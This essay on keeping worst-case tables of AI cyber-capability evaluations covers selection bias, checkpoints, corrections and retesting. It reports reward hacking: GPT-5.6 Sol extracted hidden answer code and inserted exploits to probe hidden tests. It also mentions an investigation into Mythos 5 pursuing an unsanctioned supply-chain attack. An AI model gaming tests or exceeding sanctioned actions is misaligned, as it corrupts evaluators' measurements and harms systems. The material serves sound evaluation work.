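This comes to 6.8 successes, so the tester would report about 68% on average for a model that succeeds half the time. With ten scaffolds, the average would be about 74%. The tester could do every run honestly and still publish a figure that is much too high.

So the earlier inequality, that the best observed result can't exceed the true maximum, holds for outcomes but not for observed rates. If a model has finished a range once, it can finish it, however many scaffolds the tester tried first. But an observed rate of 68% is only an estimate, and the true rate may be lower.

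The same kind of error can occur when a tester runs a model until it succeeds, then reports one success divided by the number of runs. If the true success rate is 10%, the reported rate will average about 26%, because an early success ends the test before failures can accumulate. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this.

### How large the bias can be

A simple formula shows what the size of the bias depends on. Let L be the number of set-ups, G the number of runs with each, and σ the standard deviation of a single run's score, which measures how much the score varies from run to run. If all the set-ups are equally good, the best observed average will exceed the true one by about

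bias ≈ σ√(2 ln L / G).

The derivation starts from the error in each set-up's average. Call the errors X₁ to X_L, and suppose they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s = σ/√G. For any positive number t,

e^(t·E[max X]) ≤ E[e^(t·max X)] ≤ E[e^(tX₁)] + … + E[e^(tX_L)] = L·e^(t²s²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The next holds because the largest exponential is one of the positive terms in the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

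E[max X] ≤ (ln L)/t + ts²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln L)/s. Substituting that value gives s√(2 ln L), which is the formula above.

The formula gives an upper bound on the bias, and with few set-ups the true bias is well below it. With five set-ups, ten runs each and a true success rate of 50%, σ is 0.5 and the formula gives 28 percentage points, while the exact bias is 18. The formula is more useful for showing what affects the bias. Quadrupling the runs per set-up halves it, while adding set-ups increases it only slowly. The bias is also smaller if one set-up is far better than the rest, because that set-up will usually score highest without any luck.

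In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in routing, where a system sends each question to the model most likely to answer it well. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks, then compared the usual estimate of perfect routing with a corrected one. The usual estimate of accuracy was too high by 1.2% on average and by up to 8.7%. For cost, the average bias was 37.5%, making perfect routing look cheaper than it was. Costs vary more unevenly than accuracy does, so luck plays a larger part in a low cost.

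All eleven authors list an affiliation with Martian, a company that sells model routing and so benefits if routing looks valuable. That is a reason for caution about the paper's headline claim that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. The 82% is the average reduction in errors when all 21 models get ten tries at each question and a perfect judge picks out the right answers for free, which raises average accuracy from 82.4% to 95.2%. The estimate of the bias seems less suspect, because correcting for it makes routing look worse.

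The 1.2% is little reassurance for a cyber range, however. Most of the models in the study tended to get a given question right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, which leaves little room for luck. Luck matters much more on a range that a model finishes in 3 of 10 runs. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark where the best single model solved only 36% of the tasks, the estimate for routing was 53.6% before correction and 49.1% after. The study also chose between different models, whereas several scaffolds around one model may be closer in true ability, and the bias is worst when the options are equally good.

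The reported figure also depends on whether the tester chooses one set-up for the whole test or a separate one for each task. Suppose five set-ups each have a 50% chance of success on every task, and each is run five times on each of 71 tasks. If the tester picks the set-up with the best overall score, luck on the different tasks mostly cancels out and the reported rate averages about 53%. If the tester takes the best set-up for each task and then averages those rates, the result is about 75%. Someone compiling a table from several reports can easily select the best set-up for each task by accident.

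### Choosing on some runs and reporting others

The simplest remedy is to choose the set-up using one group of runs and report its success rate from a fresh group. In the example with five scaffolds, the top scaffold might have succeeded in seven of its ten runs, but ten new runs with it would average five successes, because the luck that helped it come first doesn't carry over.

The tester doesn't need a much larger budget for this. It could make five runs with each of five scaffolds instead of ten, and use the other 25 on the scaffold that does best. The choice between scaffolds would be less certain, but those 25 runs would give a better estimate of the chosen scaffold's rate. If the tester picks a scaffold that isn't the best, the reported rate will on average be below the best scaffold's true rate, which is the safer direction for a figure meant to be a lower bound.

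Successes in the earlier runs still count towards "at least once", since the model did complete the task. A cell might therefore show 1 success in 50 selection runs and 0 in 25 fresh ones. The outcome is "yes", and the fresh rate shows that a repeat may take many attempts.

Fowler and colleagues corrected their figures by calculation instead. One method tracks how the estimate falls as the number of runs grows, then extends that curve to an unlimited number of runs. They warn that extending it from ten runs or fewer is risky, and found that the simple version of this method needs about fifty. The other method uses a statistical model of each question's difficulty and each AI model's strengths. Both methods make sense for thousands of questions, but for a range with a dozen runs, fresh runs are cheaper and much easier to explain.

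Fresh runs correct for luck but not for a scaffold tuned too closely to one test, so testers still need to develop the scaffold on other tasks.

### The highest score among checkpoints

Developers test a model repeatedly during training, so they could also report the highest score from any checkpoint. xAI evaluated Grok 4.20 throughout training, but unless otherwise noted, its model card (xAI, 2026) gives results for the final deployed checkpoint rather than the highest score from training.

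Other reports may follow a different rule, and they have often given too little detail for readers to tell how developers produced their scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) assessed several reports against the STREAM reporting standard. On the test each report described most fully, OpenAI's o3 report fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19. Developers sometimes reported the same benchmark in different ways.

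A maximum over checkpoints has the same bias as a maximum over scaffolds. If five checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 60% on a set of 100 independent questions, the best observed score will average about 66%. An earlier checkpoint may really be stronger, since later training can weaken some skills, but the public never receives that version, and an attacker could get it only by stealing it. The final checkpoint should have its own cell, and so should an earlier one if fresh runs confirm that it is stronger.

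### Runs in which the model cheated

So far every run has been either a success or a failure. When a model reaches the goal by cheating, the tester has to decide which to count it as, and that decision can affect the figure more than anything else in the calculation.

Suppose a model makes ten runs, of which three are honest successes, four are cheats and three are failures. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. If the tester discards the cheats, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. In all three cases the model succeeded at least once, because some of its successes were honest.

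METR faced this choice in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It was measuring the model's 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed this measure, which is like AISI's 80% time horizon except that the model succeeds half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR (2026) gives three estimates:

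| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

With the cheating runs discarded, the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding those runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Even before that, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

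Each treatment assumes something different about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting cheats as failures assumes it would have failed, and counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded. Discarding them assumes the remaining runs are a fair sample, which seems doubtful if the model cheats more on tasks it finds hard.

For a worst-case table, METR's standard rule is the best default, since cheating isn't evidence of the skill being tested. But 11.3 hours is an estimate from a fitted curve, and its interval starts at 5 hours. The cell should therefore include the interval and a note on how METR treated the cheating. The exploits could also be evidence for a different row about breaking into software.

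METR adds that scaffold prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. A tester could therefore fix the bugs, state more clearly what isn't allowed, and rerun the tasks on which the model cheated. If the model then succeeded without cheating, that would show it can do the task, which changing how the old runs are counted cannot show. METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

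## Changing a cell when a rerun gives a different result

Two batches of runs on the same test rarely give the same result. Testers also find mistakes in their tasks and calculations, and developers send them newer versions of a model. Any of these can change a published figure, and each requires a different kind of update to the table.

| What happened | What to do with the cell |
|---|---|
| Testers made more runs under the same conditions | Pool all the runs and recalculate the rate and its limits |
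| The checkpoint, token budget, scaffold or another condition changed | Add a new cell and leave the old one alone |
| A task, scorer or calculation was faulty | Correct every cell that depends on it, and mark any that nobody can correct |
| A success turned out to be invalid | Withdraw the success and recalculate |
| A rerun failed to repeat a verified success | Keep the success and let the rate fall |
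| The cause is unknown | Keep both figures, with their dates and sources |

These rules are based on treating a cell as a result for one model under one set of conditions, and an evaluator could reasonably choose different rules. They can also be hard to apply, because published figures often change without an explanation.

### More runs of the same model

Suppose a model finishes a cyber range in 3 of 10 runs. The testers then run the same checkpoint 10 more times, with the same scaffold and budget, and it fails every time. The second result does not by itself show that the first was a fluke, or that something has since gone wrong with the model or the test.

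The numbers don't support either conclusion. If nothing changed between the batches, the three successes could have fallen anywhere among the twenty runs. The chance that all three would fall in the first ten is

C(10, 3) / C(20, 3) = 120 / 1,140 ≈ 10.5%.

Luck alone would put all three in the same batch, whichever it was, 21% of the time. To bring the 10.5% below 5%, the testers would have needed 16 failures in a row after the first batch instead of ten.

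The cell should now read 3 of 20, or 15%, with 95% limits of about 3% and 38%. The chance of success within three tries drops from 71% to 40%. The "at least once" entry is still yes, because the model did finish the range.

Pooling the two batches removes bias only if the testers planned in advance to make the extra runs whatever the first batch showed. Otherwise, it just reduces the bias. Suppose the true success rate is 15% and the testers repeat a batch only when it contains no successes. If they replace the failed batch with the new one, the rate they report will average about 18%. If they pool the two, it will average about 16.5%.

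The testers also need to check that the conditions were the same. A company can update a closed model without changing its public name, so two batches made a month apart may come from different versions.

### A newer checkpoint

Claude Mythos Preview has two results on The Last Ones, 3 of 10 and 6 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the second came from a newer checkpoint. Pooling them would give 9 of 20, or 45%, which doesn't describe either version.

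The rise from 3 to 6 is only weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. If the two were equally good, the newer one would come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports 0 of 10 for every other model on that range. When both ranges are counted, the chance that the newer checkpoint would be this far ahead by luck falls to about 3%.

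Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found more evidence of a real difference between the checkpoints when it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. The newer checkpoint was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The earlier one was very close to GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead. Some people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI notes that they may have been right, because they were talking about the earlier version.

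The two checkpoints would need separate cells even without this evidence. If the person compiling the table merges them because the difference looks small, readers can't later use the table to check whether the difference was real.

Epoch AI's labels for the two versions, "early" and "April", can also cause mistakes. The "April" version is the one Anthropic gave on 7 April to companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. But AISI's April results came from the early version, and its results for the "April" version appeared in May. Someone who matched results to versions by month would put both sets in the wrong cells. Using the developer's own identifier for the checkpoint, if there is one, avoids this.

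The dates also show that AISI's April figure was already out of date in one respect, because Anthropic's partners had a stronger model than the one AISI was describing. AISI notes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates, so a pre-release checkpoint's cell shouldn't be used for the released model.

### A change log for The Last Ones

AISI's results for The Last Ones published after April are spread over several documents. The first figure for GPT-5.5 comes from the model's system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, which describes AISI's pre-launch tests. AISI then published its own report, which its blog lists between posts dated 28 April and 5 May. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and the news site Digital Today give figures from that report. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI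 tests*, places AISI's next post on a Wednesday, which was 13 May. In July, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which added two open-weight models.

Put in order, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, the results look like this:

| Published | Model | Result | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | Finished in 3 of 10 runs | First entry |
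| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's system card | Finished in 1 of 10 | First entry |
| Between 28 April and 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Finished in 2 of 10 | Unknown |
| 13 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Finished in 3 of 10 | Unknown |
| 13 May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Finished in 6 of 10 | New checkpoint |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 | First entry |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | First entry |

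Three different figures for GPT-5.5 appeared within a few weeks. AISI gives 3 of 10 in its May post without mentioning the earlier results or saying whether it did new runs. The Decoder also doesn't explain why the system card's figure differs from the one in AISI's report.

The figures may differ for at least three reasons. AISI may have run separate batches of ten. The pooled result would then be 6 of 30, or 20%, with limits of about 8% and 39%. It may instead have reviewed the same ten runs again and changed its verdict on some of them. The latest figure should then replace the others, making the rate 30%. Or the figures may come from different versions of the model, in which case each version needs its own cell.

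There is some reason to consider the last possibility. Before the launch, OpenAI gave AISI two checkpoints, one representative of the launch version and one with reduced refusals for cyber tasks. OpenAI's account of the range result doesn't identify which one AISI used. In May, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* described a chart from AISI as showing "GPT-5.5-Cyber", while AISI's text says GPT-5.5. AISI may have tested a different variant, or the chart may just be mislabelled.

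Luck could also explain all three results, since a model with a true success rate of 20% could easily finish once, twice or three times in ten runs. The safest entry is "finished, with 1, 2 and 3 of 10 in successive reports, cause of difference unknown". Pooling the figures without knowing more would be a mistake, because some runs might be counted two or three times.

Copying errors make the history harder to follow. Slashdot swapped the two models' figures when it reported AISI's GPT-5.5 results, listing 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 2 of 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI later published 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, so Slashdot's figure looks like independent confirmation, but it matches only because of the swap. A log entry should come from the tester's own report wherever possible.

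### Two figures for the expert tasks

The results on AISI's hardest short cyber tasks also changed. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on these expert-level tasks, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each. The Decoder's account of the GPT-5.5 report gives 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's figure rose from 66.7% in the system card to 71.4%. Mythos Preview therefore went from about six points ahead of GPT-5.5 to about three points behind.

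These changes are small. The percentages all fit a set of 21 tasks with five runs each, or 105 runs. If that is right, Mythos Preview went from 77 successes to 72, and GPT-5.5 from 70 to 75. OpenAI's card gives a margin of 15.9 percentage points either way for GPT-5.5, so neither the changes nor the reversed order is strong evidence of which model was better. The Decoder also notes that the gap was within the margin of error.

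The cause is again unknown. A switch to the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint is unlikely to explain the lower score, because that checkpoint did better on both cyber ranges. The set of tasks may have changed, but that would probably have changed GPT-5.4's score too, and it was 52.4% in both the system card and the later report. New runs and rescoring remain plausible explanations.

The system card gives GPT-5.4 a score of 71.4% for success within five tries. AISI later reported the same number as GPT-5.5's average success rate. If a table copies both figures without recording how each was calculated, the older model could appear to match the newer one.

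As of late October 2026, no post on AISI's blog was titled as a correction, so readers have to find changes like these by comparing posts. A dated list of changed figures, with a sentence on the cause of each change, would have answered most of the questions about GPT-5.5 and the expert tasks.

### When the test changes

METR's time horizons are a much better documented example. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a January revision that changed both the tasks and the software for running them. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which increased the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR generally changed or removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, models could easily cheat on them, or the scoring had errors.

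A fault in a task affects every model that attempted it, so correcting only the newest model's cell would distort any comparison with older models. METR estimated new horizons for 14 models. For some of them the change was large:

| Model | Old 50% horizon (minutes) | New 50% horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
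| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, so the revision also made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. If so, the old and new figures measure slightly different things, and a compiler shouldn't treat GPT-5's higher figure as an improvement in the model.

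METR had changed both the tasks and the software, so it tested the effect of the software separately by running five models on the old tasks with the old and new software. For Claude Opus 4.5, the software change alone lowered the estimate from 289 minutes to 270. The increase to 320 minutes in January therefore came from the new tasks and random variation between runs. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software, perhaps because its prompts or tools suited them. On the new tasks, the software made very little difference to the three models METR compared.

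METR didn't produce new estimates for the other 19 of its 33 models. Some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major scaffold changes, and some had been so far behind the best models of their time that a new estimate was unlikely to change the trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the public tracker for these results, keeps the old and new versions available. A worst-case table could do the same and label the cells without new estimates "old task set".

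Another approach is to keep part of the test fixed. By July 2026 AISI had 96 short cyber tasks but used only 70 of them to compare models over time. This keeps old results usable without running every model again, but it gives less detail, especially at the expert level. Only eight of the 70 are expert tasks, so passing or failing one of them changes the expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

### METR's correction of March 2026

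On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated time horizons, without changing the tasks or the runs. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the mistake.

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t is the time a task takes a person, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply the chance falls. METR meant to choose the values of h and β that made the observed successes and failures most likely. Its software instead chose the values that maximised

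C × (log-likelihood of the results) − β², with C = 10.

The second term is a penalty on steep curves, a technique called regularisation. It made every curve a little flatter than the data supported. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks, so its curve reaches 50% only near the longest ones. Flattening that curve moves the 50% point to even longer tasks, which makes the horizon too long. For weak models, the 50% horizon tended to be too short. The 80% horizons were generally too short for all models, because a flatter curve drops below 80% at shorter tasks.

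The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models' 50% horizons. The earlier models' 80% horizons changed more. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes after the correction. METR left the penalty in its code but raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

METR recalculated the horizons from the runs it already had, so no model had to attempt a task again. This kind of error is therefore much easier to fix than a faulty task, and testers can fix it even for models that are no longer available, but only if they have kept the result of every run. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can check the recalculation or try their own.

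METR added a dated line about the change to the tracker's list of updates and mentioned it in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The post of 20 March explains the mistake and charts the old and new values for each model. Together, these come close to the record a worst-case table needs, which should give the date, the cause, the affected cells and both values.

Readers can still get the wrong value in two ways. First, the name "Time Horizon 1.1" stayed the same after the correction on 3 March, so it can refer to a value from before or after that date. The figures in the January table, including 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, are from before. Second, the tracker's FAQ, in a version that includes updates up to May 2026, still lists GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is close to its value on the old tasks and well below the 214 minutes METR reported in January.

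METR also tried other defensible ways of calculating the horizon, and some changed it more than the mistake had. Other curve shapes would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR kept its main method and reported these results as signs of uncertainty.

A calculation that doesn't do what the testers intended needs correcting as soon as they find out. If a different method is equally reasonable, it is better to report its result alongside the original figure, since testers who switched methods freely could pick the one that gave the answer they preferred.

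### Withdrawing a success

A reviewer may discover that a single successful run was invalid because the model found the answer in a file left behind by mistake, or attacked the scoring software instead of the target. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that the institute reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, so that cheating doesn't inflate them. The paper doesn't claim that this review catches every case, so testers may still have to withdraw a success after publication.

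The effect of withdrawing a success depends on how many others there are. If AISI had to withdraw one of the early Mythos Preview checkpoint's three successes, the result would become 2 of 10 and the model would still have finished The Last Ones. GPT-5.5's result in the system card was 1 of 10, so if that run proved invalid, the entry for that test would change from "finished" to "not finished". A second reviewer should therefore check any cell that depends on a single success before it goes into the table. METR has several people check runs flagged for possible cheating before it finalises any rescoring.

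Testers should check failures as carefully as successes. A run may have failed because the network crashed or a tool stopped responding, which is not evidence of what the model can do. If reviewers examine only the successes, their corrections can only lower the figure.

The change log should keep the withdrawn success and the reason it was removed from the table. Otherwise someone who finds the original report may put it back.

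When nobody can repeat a verified success, the table should still show it, together with the failures. If a model finishes a range once in ten runs and then fails a hundred times under the same conditions, the table should show one success and 109 failures. The pooled rate is 0.9%, with an upper limit of about 5%. That isn't necessarily negligible, because at a rate of 0.9% an attacker who made fifty attempts would have about a 37% chance of at least one success.

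### Should a worst-case figure ever go down?

A simple rule would let worst-case cells rise but never fall. This is reasonable because later failures don't undo an earlier success. The rule would also stop a developer from erasing an alarming result by testing the model again with less effort.

A rule that keeps the highest result in each cell would preserve mistakes as well as discoveries. It would have prevented METR's March correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It would also bias success rates upward, as reporting the best of several scaffolds does. If a model's true rate is 30% and testers run five batches of ten over a year, a cell that keeps the highest rate will show about 47% on average.

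Time horizons are even less suited to the rule, because better performance can produce a lower estimate. When METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing those failures made the fitted curve steeper, so it dropped below 50% at a shorter task length. The highest published estimate is therefore not a lower bound on what the model can do.

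The alternative is to show the latest estimate, so that the table includes corrections. For some benchmarks in its index, Epoch AI uses the most recent score when OpenAI's system cards give several for the same model on one test. It does not apply this rule when the test's set-up changes. OpenAI rebuilt one of its sets of hacking puzzles between o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch AI treats the results from before and after the change separately.

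Always using the latest estimate can remove a real capability from a worst-case table. A model with a true success rate of 15% will fail all of its next ten runs about 20% of the time. If the new batch replaced the old one, the table would change from "finished in 3 of 10 runs" to "finished in 0 of 10", and a reader could reasonably conclude that the model was unable to finish. The latest published figure may also come from a smaller budget or a weaker scaffold, or from tests done before those in an earlier report.

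The better solution is to update the parts of the cell differently. The strongest outcome stays unless someone shows that it was invalid. The success rate is calculated from all comparable runs, so it can rise or fall, as can a fitted estimate such as a time horizon. A rerun with less effort has different conditions, so it goes in its own cell and doesn't overwrite anything.

The table needs a change log under any of these rules. GPT-5.5's published results on The Last Ones happened to rise each time, so keeping the highest figure and keeping the latest would both give 3 of 10. A reader who saw only that figure would not know that two earlier reports had given lower ones, or that the reason for the difference was unknown.

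## Deciding when to retest and when to retire a test

A figure in the table can become misleading even if it was measured correctly. A model's weights may stay the same for a year while people build better scaffolds for it and computing gets cheaper, so an attacker may get much more out of it than the testers did. New models also appear, and a row that leaves them out no longer shows the strongest capability available. Testers can't rerun everything each time something changes, so they have to decide which changes justify new runs.

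### Events that should reopen a cell

| Event | What to rerun first | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| A new checkpoint | Tests that the old checkpoint nearly passed | Tests far beyond the old checkpoint |
| A better scaffold | Models that came close to finishing | Models that already succeed every time |
| Cheaper computing | Cells marked "still rising" | Cells marked "flat" |
| An error in the test | Results that the error could have caused | Results that the error made less likely |
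| A real incident | The capability that the incident involved | Unrelated rows |

Cheaper computing doesn't always require a new run. If the price of tokens halved, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would cost $84 instead of $168, which the tester could work out from the old data. But an attacker with a fixed budget could also afford twice as many tokens per run. If the model was still improving at the old limit, the extra tokens could improve its results, and only new runs can show by how much.

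When testers discover an error in a test, they have reason to doubt the successes if it made the test too easy, or the failures if it made the test too hard. The router error in Zero Energy made the range easier, so the two Astra models need new runs on a corrected version. GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite the error, so its new run can wait.

An incident can reveal a capability missing from the table, but it rarely provides enough information to fill in a cell. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took down some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. Unless investigators establish which model the attackers used and how much of the work the attackers did themselves, nobody can enter the attack as a result. The attack is still a good reason to test the models that could have carried it out. Incidents during testing are easier to use because the testers have the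 records. In October 2026, AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. The steps the model completed could point to a capability worth testing separately.

The release of a strong open-weight model should also prompt testing, and testers can partly plan for it. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber capabilities during 2027. He cites AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so that lag would end between January and March 2027. Testers could reserve time and money for those months without knowing which model will arrive.

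### Events or a fixed schedule

Testing only after events depends on someone noticing them. A company can update a model without announcing it, and a criminal group that builds a better scaffold won't publish it. A fixed schedule eventually catches such changes, but it spends money on cells where nothing has happened. It can also leave long gaps, since a model released the day after a six-monthly test could go almost half a year without being checked.

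The right interval depends on how fast the field is moving. If the strongest result in a row doubles every D months, and readers can tolerate a figure that is too low by a factor of f, then

longest interval = D × log₂ f.

A retest schedule based on a forecast needs shortening when models improve faster than the forecast. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the leading models on its cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. To keep the newest model's time horizon no more than 40% above the table's figure, the table would have needed an update every 3.9 months on the first estimate and every 2.3 months on the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, though The Decoder notes that it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

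It seems best to retest after events that could change a result, and also to set a maximum age for each cell. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does roughly this. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk, and they must update the report if they have reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include further training, new tools, more computing at the time of use, serious incidents, and better methods of evaluation. If the company makes such a change itself, it must update the report before releasing the changed model.

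The code also requires an updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models on the market. It allows exceptions, for instance when the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, or when a more capable model will arrive within a month. The first exception would be a mistake on its own, because a better scaffold can raise the worst-case figure of an unchanged model. The duty to respond to better evaluation methods should cover that case if the company hears about the scaffold.

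OpenAI's 2025 safety policy ties retesting mainly to events. It calls for a new assessment when a model substantially advances the frontier, when an update brings an unexpectedly large gain, or when OpenAI changes how it deploys a model, for example by releasing the weights. OpenAI was rewriting the policy in August 2026, so these triggers may change. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026 relies more on a schedule, with a Risk Report every three to six months that covers capabilities, threats and protections together.

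None of these rules guarantees that a particular cell is up to date, because a company can revise its overall judgement of a model without rerunning the test behind that cell.

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem in systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works, and start to go out of date as soon as new trials appear. Some reviewers keep a living review, which they update as evidence comes in. Cochrane, an international network that publishes medical reviews, advises doing this only when the answer matters to a decision, the existing evidence is uncertain, and new evidence is likely. Many questions don't meet all three conditions, and an ordinary review is enough for them.

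Living reviews in medicine separate looking for evidence from updating the conclusion. Reviewers search often, typically every month, but may delay redoing the analysis if the new studies are unlikely to change it. They report the date of the last search even when they found nothing. Testers could maintain a worst-case table the same way, checking monthly for new checkpoints, scaffolds and incidents, and doing new runs only where the check finds something important. The comparison isn't exact, because medical reviewers mostly wait for other people's trials, whereas testers usually have to produce the new evidence themselves. Since updating a table therefore takes more work, it is even more useful to keep the quick check separate from the update.

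### Spending runs where they could change a decision

A new run is most useful when its result could move a cell in the table past a threshold that someone will act on. GPT-6.2 Astra has already solved the Zero Energy range twelve times, so a thirteenth run there would change nobody's plans. A first success by a cheap open-weight model might affect many decisions, because no company could withdraw the model or monitor its use.

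AISI's open-source tool optstop addresses the narrower problem of when to stop repeating a test. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that evaluators usually choose the number of runs in advance. They may then keep measuring what they already know and run out of money before settling the harder cases.

The tool takes in the score of each run, the task it belongs to, and the group it belongs to, such as one model on one set of tasks. The evaluator also states the type of score and how precise the estimates should be. From the scores so far, optstop calculates a credible interval, which is the range likely to contain the true success rate under its statistical assumptions. If the interval runs from θ_L to θ_U, the main rule is to stop when

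θ_U − θ_L < δ,

where δ is the precision target. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes the default as a 97% interval. With δ set at 0.05, runs stop once that interval is narrower than five percentage points. A second rule stops them if the interval has almost ceased to shrink. If neither rule applies, the test runs to its planned end.

Optstop applies these rules to single tasks and to groups of tasks. It can stop repeating a task once the result is clear, and it can stop testing the whole group once the average is precise enough. It estimates that average with a statistical model that lets tasks differ in difficulty but uses the results on some to improve the estimates for others. The tasks have to come in random order, or the average at an early stop might reflect only the easy ones.

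Pilditch tried optstop on nine combinations of score type and performance level, using public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond. Each combination had about 200 tasks, each repeated ten times, for roughly 2,000 runs. Pilditch completed all the runs and recorded where optstop would have stopped, so that the shortened results could be compared with the full ones. Optstop would have skipped 57% to 97% of the runs, and 81% on average. The shortened scores differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

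These large savings won't carry over to most cyber tests. For pass/fail scores, early stopping cut the number of runs by 59% to 84%, and even the quickest case still needed about 320. AISI's five runs at each of 71 short cyber tasks total only 355, so there would be little to save at the same precision. That precision is even harder to reach on a single cyber range. If a model succeeds about half of the time, a 97% interval narrower than five points takes roughly 1,900 runs, and even a model that succeeds every time would need about 60. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on Zero Energy, 60 runs would cost around $10,000. Pilditch also warns that leaner test designs leave less room for early stopping.

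A precise average can also miss the worst case. When optstop stops a whole group, it skips any tasks that the model hasn't yet attempted. In the trials with continuous scores between 0 and 1, it would have stopped after 54 to 142 runs, before the model had tried all 200 tasks. That is fine for estimating an average, but the most dangerous task the model could do might have been among those skipped. Someone filling in a worst-case table should require at least one attempt at every task, or put the hardest tasks in their own group so that success on easy tasks can't end testing on hard ones.

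There is a similar danger when successes are rare, because a string of failures can make a low success rate look settled. Optstop therefore requires more evidence when its estimate is below 1%, by multiplying the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. Pilditch tested this on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. Optstop stopped after 120 runs without the multiplier, estimating 2.7%, and after 910 runs with it, estimating 0.8%.

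In that experiment, however, Pilditch had set the safeguard to apply below 10% instead of the default 1%. The estimate of 2.7% is above the default limit, so the safeguard might not have switched on in time with that setting. The default limit also gives no special protection to a model that succeeds 5% of the time, although an attacker could easily make enough attempts to benefit from such a model. A worst-case tester would benefit from raising the limit.

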